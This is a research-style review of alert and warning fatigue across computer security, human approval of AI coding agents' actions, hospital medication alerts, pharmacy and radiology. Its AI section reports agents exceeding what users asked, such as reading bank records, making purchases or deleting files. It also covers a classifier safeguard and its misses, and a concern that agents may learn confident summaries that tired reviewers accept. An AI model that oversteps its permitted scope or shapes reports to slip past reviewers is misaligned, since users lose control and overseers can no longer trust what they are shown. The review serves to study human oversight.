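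*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an experiment in which participants partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were but kept responding to uninformative ones until the end. An alarm with a poor record can therefore still take up attention.

### Seeing the same warning again

Repetition can weaken people's response even to accurate warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings. It fell less for warnings that changed their appearance.

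Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed 15 people for five days. Each day the participants viewed 260 images in a scanner, most of them repeated, and rated the severity of the warnings. Twenty of the images were new each day, so the team could distinguish familiarity with an image from general tiredness. Brain responses to repeated warnings fell both within each day and over the week. They partly recovered overnight, but the scans showed no significant recovery by the fifth day.

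A weaker brain response does not necessarily change behaviour, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They asked 102 students to install and rank three apps every weekday on their own phones. Before each installation, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The students knew they should refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and that they could lose course credit if they ignored this rule too often. At first they refused 87% of such apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those whose warnings changed colour, layout or animation refused 76%.

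The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so overload cannot explain the decline. They may have reasonably concluded from experience that installing a risky app had no bad consequences. But a new colour or animation made a difference of 21 percentage points despite carrying no information about an app's risk, so some of the decline looks like desensitisation. Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after at least a day without warnings, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

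Three weeks is too short to know whether people eventually ignore changing warnings too. Their refusal rate had already fallen by 11 points.

### Accepting a machine's advice

Automation bias includes both following a system's bad advice (too much compliance) and overlooking a problem that the system did not mention (too much reliance). A related term, *complacency*, means checking an automated system less than its reliability justifies.

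In their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Complacency appeared mainly when people had other work to do at the same time. In flight simulations, for example, participants missed many more failures of an automatic monitor when they also had to steer and manage fuel than when watching the monitor was their only job. One demanding side task may therefore be enough to cause poor review, even when there are few items to check.

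The recent low catch rate among Anthropic's paid testers suggests that people can still be poor at checking what an AI system proposes, though deference is only one possible reason.

### From students to working reviewers

Experimenters control what each participant sees, so their results are good evidence that rarity, repetition and false alarms can each cause people to respond less. The percentages are harder to apply to professionals. Fleck and Mitroff's participants judged 1,400 displays at under three seconds each. Fleck and Mitroff report that radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, while airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag. The experiments therefore resemble airport screening much more than radiology.

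The students in these experiments lack airport screeners' training. Many objects look very different in an X-ray image, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need repeated training to recognise them. A screener who misses a bomb also faces far worse consequences than a student who misses a letter T. This could make screeners search for longer, but the pressure of a waiting line could make them search more quickly.

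Regulators have had to set limits without knowing the net effect of these influences. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time.

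## People approving the actions of AI agents

A programmer who uses an AI coding agent has to screen its actions while doing another job. The agent takes one action at a time, and when an action needs permission, the software pauses and shows it in an approval prompt. The user can allow it, refuse it, or tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind. Claude Code lets its agent read and search files without permission, but Anthropic says developers still have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to prompts.

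In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier handles routine approvals instead of the user. The classifier is a second AI model that blocks actions it rates as dangerous or unauthorised. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations to keep them from leading it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

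### One dangerous command per session

To support the change, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

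| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six of the commands that got past the classifier, so using both checks together would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

With so many testers, chance could move their catch rate of 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The study's design raises larger doubts. The testers had less to lose than real users, were not working on their own projects, and lacked an owner's knowledge of which files and databases matter. But knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, so it is hard to say how far their rate is from that of ordinary users.

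Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could equally mean that one tester in seven is reliably careful or that every tester has a one-in-seven chance of noticing. An employer would want to know which, because it could select careful people in the first case but would need a different system in the second.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment. It had earlier found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the experiment, and advertises that customers who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, though it would be hard to produce a gap of 75 percentage points through favourable analysis alone.

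### How much of the failure was fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like an effect of volume, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned when each tester saw the dangerous command. If sessions lasted a fixed time, only testers who answered quickly would have reached the fiftieth prompt, so the group that saw it late would have contained more hasty people from the start. Anthropic also does not report the size of that group.

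Even taken at face value, the decline accounts for few of the misses. If all the testers had performed at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The other 874 misses, 96% of the total, would still have happened. Rest breaks could have raised the catch rate to 17% at best.

The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, or deferred to the machine. The rarity of dangerous commands probably contributed too, but when only 2% of Fleck and Mitroff's displays contained a tool, people searching for one still found 69% of the tools. Those people knew what they were looking for, whereas the testers had come to do a coding job and nobody had told them to watch for danger.

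Catch rates are much higher in experiments that make reviewing the main task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

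For another group, a model had already approved eight of the harmless actions, leaving ten of the 18 prompts. This group spent about 12 seconds per prompt instead of eight but blocked no more of the overreach (53.9%). However, even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone out. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, since 88% of the first group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

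A prompt can also fail by leaving out information the reviewer needs. A request to email a report to an approved auditor looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the report from records the user wanted kept private. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the prompt.

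| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers also refused more harmless requests, but not enough to explain the gain. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones, was about 1.3 with the short description and about 1.8 with the consequence summary. Most of the gain came from adding information. Organising it added a further small gain, which could be due to chance because each group had only 20 people.

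Better prompts take longer to read. At these speeds, a developer with 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes reading short descriptions or 55 minutes reading consequence summaries. Reviewers who have to get through a fixed number of prompts may not have time to read the summaries.

### Approving plans and approving steps

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. But according to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work, so they do not simply agree to whatever Claude Code shows them.

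The 39% should not be read as a catch rate, however, because people may also reject a plan when they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, and rejecting it before the work has begun wastes little effort. Plans can also reveal that an agent has misunderstood the task, which is the problem developers most often act on. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

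Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to review its actions more closely than other developers do. In the same survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues found that this remained true after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and people who follow security news may simply be more honest about their habits.

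In interviews with 17 developers, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, identified four forms of oversight: planning with the agent, setting limits in advance, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result. An approved plan leaves open which commands the agent will run, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that 16 people who took part in an agent's decisions step by step noticed errors that a review at the end would have missed. This supports stopping at the steps that involve a real choice rather than at every shell command, since a command is often just a detail of a choice already made.

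Many users no longer approve every step. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that users still see.

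A tool that learns such rules from what the user usually approves may be learning from approvals given out of fatigue. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance for four categories, such as spending money, and chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked them, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action.

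### Damage outside the laboratory

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

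This comparison is observational. Users chose their own mode, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. How sessions were flagged matters most, because the rates count only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The comparison could also understate auto mode's advantage if people give it longer and riskier jobs.

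Some evidence of the damage comes from public complaints rather than from Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 reports of agents misusing files in 13 products, from February 2024 to March 2026. An AI agent labelled the causes and the researchers checked its labels. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do (a few reports involved both).

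So in most of those 105 cases, nobody examined the harmful action at all. Zhong and colleagues blame the number of prompts, saying that users switch them off rather than answer hundreds in a session. This is plausible, but complaints about damaged files cannot show how often people who kept the prompts on avoided damage. Checking afterwards can be too late, because in 40% of the incidents with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

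### Whether people should keep approving routine actions

The case for replacing routine approval with a classifier is that a classifier that misses one dangerous command in nine is still a large improvement if users would otherwise click through the prompts or turn them off. On August 8, 2026, the software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

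Anthropic acknowledges that in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Human reviewers should have an advantage in such cases when they are the users, because they know what they meant, but the hired testers in the experiment had little chance to use it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense if people review a few important changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed a stream of minor ones, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

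Mitchell and colleagues argue that the deeper problem builds up over months. Someone who delegates work to an agent gets less practice at the work, loses track of what the agent is doing, and so becomes worse at judging it. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer." They also describe a feedback loop in which agents trained on user approvals may learn to produce confident summaries that a tired reviewer will accept.

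Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to output targets that punish careful review. They would also plant known errors in the agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. But they also propose automated checks and limits within which an agent can act without approval, so that people can focus on the decisions that need their attention. This brings them closer to Anthropic than their paper's title suggests. They still disagree about the remaining reviewer. Under auto mode, that person hears from the agent mainly when something has gone wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone who has not been following the work is least prepared at that point.

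Most of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people's own accounts. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) offer a small direct test in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

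Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, which supports the worry about losing skills. But people with more experience of AI agents did no worse than others, so the study found no sign that using agents had already made them poorer reviewers.

The programmers also improved during the session, from fixing 28% of defects in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two sets, the researchers had shown them how their first solutions turned out, though practice may also have helped. The effect of an obvious failure was brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The size of the drop is very uncertain with numbers this small, but if planted errors work the same way, an office would have to plant them often.

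Willison responded to the dispute by looking for productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. An agent confined this way can take fewer dangerous actions, and its user has fewer prompts to answer.

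## Medication alerts and reminders in hospitals and clinics

Hospitals used approval prompts long before AI agents existed. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order and may show a warning that the doctor must answer before the order goes through. Hospitals log the answers, and researchers have studied these logs since about 2000. Most studies count how often doctors override the warnings, and far fewer check whether the overrides were right, which requires reading the patients' charts.

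### From an order to an override

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore used in 2013. When a doctor tried to sign a patient's orders, the software compared each drug with the patient's record, using rules from a database that the hospital licensed from an outside company. It checked for recorded allergies and past reactions, other orders of the same drug, and interactions with the patient's other drugs. The database graded interactions by severity, and the hospital decided how severe one had to be to trigger a warning. If any rule matched, a window opened, and the doctor had to click "Override" to place the order or "Erase Order" to cancel it.

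About a quarter of medication orders triggered at least one alert, and one order could trigger up to 18. The alert window showed a trivial duplicate and a serious allergy in the same font and colour. One click answered all the alerts, so the log does not record which of them the doctor was responding to.

A logged override shows only that the order went ahead. The doctor may have dismissed the alert unread, or read it and ordered extra blood tests. Acceptances are also hard to interpret. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that many physicians who cancelled an order after an alert then prescribed the same thing again. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners. When an alert led a clinician to change an order, the software did not keep the original, so the researchers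 had no record of the mistakes the alerts caught.

A dangerous order can go through for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) point out in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* that the system may fail to detect the danger, or the doctor may misunderstand the alert. A doctor can also cause a medication error by following an alert and cancelling a sound order.

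### Whether the overrides were right

Clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts in the 17 papers that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed. Those figures are more than twenty years old, but later ones are similar. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, published in 2020, reports that doctors in one emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

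Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, also examined whether the overrides were appropriate, using three years of alerts from a 793-bed teaching hospital. The same group published a study of outpatient prescribing in 2014. A third set of figures comes from six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017.

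| Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics | 53% of 157,483 | 53% of a sample of 600 |
| Hospital wards | 73% | About 60% |
| Intensive care | 88.5% of 24,231 | 82% of 2,448 |

If the reviewed overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about 25 of every 100 alerts in the clinics, 29 on the wards and 16 in intensive care. The comparison is rough because the software and the alert types differed. Intensive care had the highest override rate but probably the fewest wrong overrides per 100 alerts.

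Many of the alerts were bad. The intensive care staff often overrode allergy warnings about acetaminophen (paracetamol), but in 90% of those cases the recorded allergy was to a product that combined it with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. The software also warned about taking two anticoagulants together when the doctor was stopping one to start the other. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that in many of their reasons for overriding an alert, clinicians state that it was inaccurate.

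A high override rate may not be a sign of a bad doctor. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Between 2009 and 2011, their clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, and judged 68% of the sampled overrides appropriate.

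However, an appropriate override does not prove that anyone read the alert. If 80% of alerts are wrong, a doctor who dismisses every one unread will override appropriately 80% of the time. In a survey that van der Sijs cites, 22% of general practitioners admitted to overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

A better test is whether doctors treat correct and false alerts differently. In a 2002 study of doses for patients with weak kidneys, which van der Sijs also cites, doctors overrode 68% of all alerts but only 48% of the correct ones. Since more than a third of the alerts were false, the doctors must have overridden nearly all of the false ones. They were therefore reading at least some of the alerts, but if every correct alert called for a change, they caught only about 52% of the cases that needed one.

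Override rates also vary widely by type of alert. The intensive care staff overrode 97% of kidney-related alerts but only 2% of warnings about drugs that are risky for older patients. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, suggest that similar override rates for every type would be stronger evidence of fatigue. But people can also learn to ignore one type. On Nanji and colleagues' wards, reviewers judged 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts appropriate, but only 2% of overrides of suggestions to change a drug because of the patient's kidneys. Doctors may have stopped reading the kidney alerts, or the alerts may not have made the danger clear.

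### Testing overload against desensitisation

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), tested two explanations for alert fatigue using records from January 2010 to June 2013. The 112 primary care clinicians they studied, in and around New York City, received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts.

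If overload causes fatigue, clinicians with more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more useless alerts should accept a smaller share of their alerts. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a proxy for useless alerts, counting those the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. If desensitisation is the cause, a new reminder should work well at first and then become less effective.

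| Difference between clinicians | Relative difference in the share of reminders accepted |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits per year | 1% higher (not statistically significant) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |

A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would thus be expected to accept 14% if they received one more per visit. The number of patients made no difference. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, which was for the flu vaccine, and late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported overload, from complex work and uninformative alerts, more than desensitisation.

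The 30% figure may reflect a limit on how much clinicians can do in a visit. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians acted on the same number of reminders however many they received, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error (18% to 40%). Patients would then receive as much recommended care as before, even though the acceptance rate fell.

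The same arithmetic appears in *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, which describes the redesign of one advisory. After the redesign, the advisory fired 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12, but staff still clicked its link 0.67 times per patient, so the response rate per alert fell from 60% to 14%.

Clinicians could also have good reasons to accept fewer repeats. A patient who refuses a vaccine in March will often refuse it in May, and clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode its repeats 88% of the time. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) reports that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. But lower acceptance of repeats probably explains only part of the 10% fall. If clinicians accepted 25% of first-time reminders and 12% of repeats, for example, raising the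 share of repeats from 26% to 31% would lower overall acceptance by only about 3%. Loss of attention could explain the rest, or the clinicians with many repeats could differ in other ways.

This study used averages for each clinician and did not compare a clinician's busy days with quiet ones, so differences between clinicians are a serious problem. If the overload explanation were right, extra drug alerts should have lowered the acceptance of reminders, but the last row of the table shows that they were associated with nearly twice as much acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suggest that some unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many drugs, was responsible. An unmeasured feature could equally explain the results that support overload.

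The lack of a link with patient numbers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because annual totals are a poor guide to the time available for each patient. Someone who sees 600 patients a year may work only two days a week and be very rushed on both. The test of desensitisation covered only six reminders, shown to people who already received more than 4,000 a year and may have become desensitised to the format long before. The drug alerts could not show whether desensitisation occurred, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and that rate could hardly fall further.

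One alert did become less effective over time. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) followed 178 physicians whose software prompted them to refer suitable patients to a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, their response rate fell from about 50% to 35%, and their referral rate from 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. This looks like desensitisation, but the physicians may also have referred their most suitable patients first. Ignoring a recruitment prompt does not endanger a patient, so doctors could keep paying attention to drug warnings for longer.

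A more recent recruitment trial suggests that repeating such prompts achieves little. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* reports that a hospital's software showed 216 clinicians 1,191 prompts in 2023 to enrol heart failure patients. Clinicians enrolled 23 of 145 eligible patients, typically after two prompts. At first, the median eligible patient generated 12 prompts. Clinicians also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts on days when they received one of these prompts.

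Counting inappropriate overrides would give better evidence on overload than counting all overrides. Ancker and colleagues cite a small 2011 chart review of interaction alerts involving the blood thinner warfarin, in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts the clinician received at the same time. This supports the usual account of alert fatigue more directly than any override rate, though it covers only one drug.

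### The search for an ideal number of alerts

In the early studies, Van der Sijs saw no pattern of higher override rates at hospitals with more alerts. Such a pattern would be expected if volume were the main cause of overrides. In two of the studies, alerts appeared on 11% of orders and doctors overrode 68% and 78% of them. In another, alerts appeared on 30% of orders and doctors overrode 55%. There were too few studies to rule out a relationship, and they covered different kinds of alert. But a 2014 study that Ancker and colleagues cite also found no correlation between alert volume and override rates.

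Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues tried to find the best daily alert load in *The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital* (2017). They analysed 562,799 alerts that 4,575 prescribers and other staff saw in 2013 and 2014. The response rate, meaning how often people changed or cancelled an order after an alert, peaked at 38% among those who saw 49 alerts in a day. The researchers had expected it to fall as people saw more alerts.

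The estimate of 49 alerts a day is not a sound target for hospitals. It does not adjust for which prescribers received that many alerts, and Dexheimer and colleagues suggest that some kinds of prescriber may both trigger many alerts and rely on them more. When several alerts appeared together, one cancellation could count as a response to all of them. The best number also varied by alert type, from 22 a day for dose alerts to 60 for interaction alerts.

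Two other results from the same hospital relate more directly to the causes of fatigue. Junior doctors responded at a fairly constant rate from the start of their training, which is evidence against desensitisation over months or years. Staff changed orders most often in the middle of the night and least often around 7 a.m. Dexheimer and colleagues note that doctors place many orders under time pressure during morning rounds.

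The right number of alerts also depends on how serious the risk is. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study at Brigham and Women's Hospital, one clinician said that false alarms were tolerable for more serious risks, which agrees with signal detection theory.

### Switching alerts off

In January 2014, Knight and colleagues' hospital stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept showing severe ones. The table compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The last three rows cover only orders that triggered a single alert.

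| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders with an alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Orders with an alert that staff cancelled | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 2.1% (398 of 19,217) | 3.9% (175 of 4,461) |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this does not show that staff paid more attention. They may always have accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and about 1.5% of the intermediate ones. Removing the intermediate alerts would then raise the average without changing responses to severe ones. The same may be true at a children's hospital that Ancker and colleagues mention, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts.

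The duplicate and allergy alerts provide a better test because the hospital did not change them. If excess alerts had been tiring staff, their response to these two types should have improved, but it stayed the same for one and fell for the other. Perhaps alerts on 16% of orders were still too many for staff to recover. Even if staff became no more attentive, the change helped them by preventing thousands of interruptions.

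Hospitals can also change how an alert appears and who receives it. One health system replaced a frequent pop-up about COVID precautions with a less intrusive prompt and cut the number of alerts by 80%. The share of symptomatic COVID admissions with precautions ordered rose from 23% to 61%. This increase is stronger evidence than an acceptance rate because it measures what happened to patients, although the redesign changed several things at once.

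A 2019 review of 39 studies by Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng concluded that hospitals may be able to reduce alert fatigue through interaction design and by tailoring alerts to clinical roles. For example, a hospital might send an alert that needs a daily check to a pharmacist instead of interrupting the prescriber. Acceptance varied by role in Ancker and colleagues' data, with nurse practitioners accepting 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%. But higher acceptance is an improvement only if the alerts are right, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may accept more because they have less training in pharmacology.

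### Filters that use AI

Newer systems use machine learning to select which orders to flag. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes MedAware, a commercial product used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

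The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If so, the total number of prescribing changes fell by a factor of about 12, and the filter's value depends on whether the lost changes mattered. MedAware can find problems that the older rules miss. At two medical centres in Boston, about 80% of a sample of its alerts were clinically valid, and the existing system would not have produced 68% of all MedAware's alerts.

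*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, also from 2026, objects that filters that learn from clinicians' past responses could learn to repeat their mistakes. In Nanji's outpatient study, clinicians overrode 78% of kidney-related recommendations, but reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. A filter that hid whatever clinicians usually override would improve the override rate by hiding most of these warnings.

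An alternative is to use facts about the patient, such as a record of having taken the drug before without a reaction. One prototype of this kind, HELIOT, was more accurate than conventional allergy alerts when its developers tested it on synthetic patients, according to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026).

### Harm to patients

Most overrides do no detectable harm. In three studies from 2001 to 2004 that van der Sijs cites, adverse events followed between 2.3% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of the studies also assessed whether better decisions could have prevented the events. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

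In the Boston intensive care units, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all of these injuries could have had another cause, and many were changes in heart rhythm measurements. One patient had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode an interaction alert, and died a few days later. The override may have been related to the arrest, but the patient's heart tracing was already abnormal on admission.

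These figures do not show how many wrong overrides were due to the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues found that only one of 22 systematic reviews offered a way to measure alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose identifying fatigue by a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, after accounting for other influences. This would be a clear improvement on override rates, but it requires a baseline from before the fatigue set in, which may be hard to get because many clinicians have been dismissing alerts for their whole careers.

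## Pharmacists, image readers and the question of decision fatigue

A pharmacist usually has to verify a hospital doctor's drug order before the patient gets the drug. If the pharmacist approves a bad order, someone may notice later and report the error. Unlike override logs, these reports give researchers evidence that a particular approval was wrong. Breast screening programmes have even better records, because they learn which women turned out to have cancer.

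### Pharmacists verifying orders

Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, compared busy and quiet shifts at a large hospital in Houston, and published the results with colleagues in a journal in 2015. Over one year, 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders and staff reported 92 errors, or about five per 100,000 orders. Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely* gives the rates by workload:

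| Orders verified per pharmacist in the shift | Reported errors per 100 shifts |
|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 2.58 |
| 201 to 400 | 8.44 |
| More than 400 | 11.11 |

Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015) quotes the researchers as saying that the risk was highest above 400 orders. But the risk is measured in errors per shift, and a shift with more orders has more chances for error. A "shift" here seems to mean everyone on duty, since the year had about 1,100 day, evening and night shifts. Dividing the 92 errors by that number gives 8.4 per 100 shifts, which fits the table.

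Suppose the three groups averaged 150, 300 and 450 orders per pharmacist, with the same number of pharmacists on duty. Errors per order would be about 64% higher in the middle group than in the lowest, but 12% lower in the top group than in the middle. If busy shifts also had more pharmacists, their total number of orders would be larger still, and errors per order might not have risen at all. The study is therefore weak support for a limit of 400.

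The reports were also voluntary, so the 92 errors are only those that someone noticed and reported. A catch rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many bad orders the pharmacists stopped. The researchers called for more work to find a safe maximum number of orders per hour. An hourly figure would be more useful than one per shift, since 400 orders leave 72 seconds each in an eight-hour shift but 108 seconds in a twelve-hour one.

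### Radiologists reading faster

*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (Lu, Talangbayan and colleagues, 2015) tested reading speed experimentally, using 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Five radiologists read scans at either their normal speed or a faster one. They made major misses in 6 of 60 readings at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed, and four of the five did worse when hurrying.

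That is a large effect, but the study was very small. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, two critics, Muroff and Berlin, object to generalising from a few radiologists and a few scans. Lu and colleagues made people read faster than they normally would, as a growing queue does, so their result is not evidence that naturally fast readers are careless.

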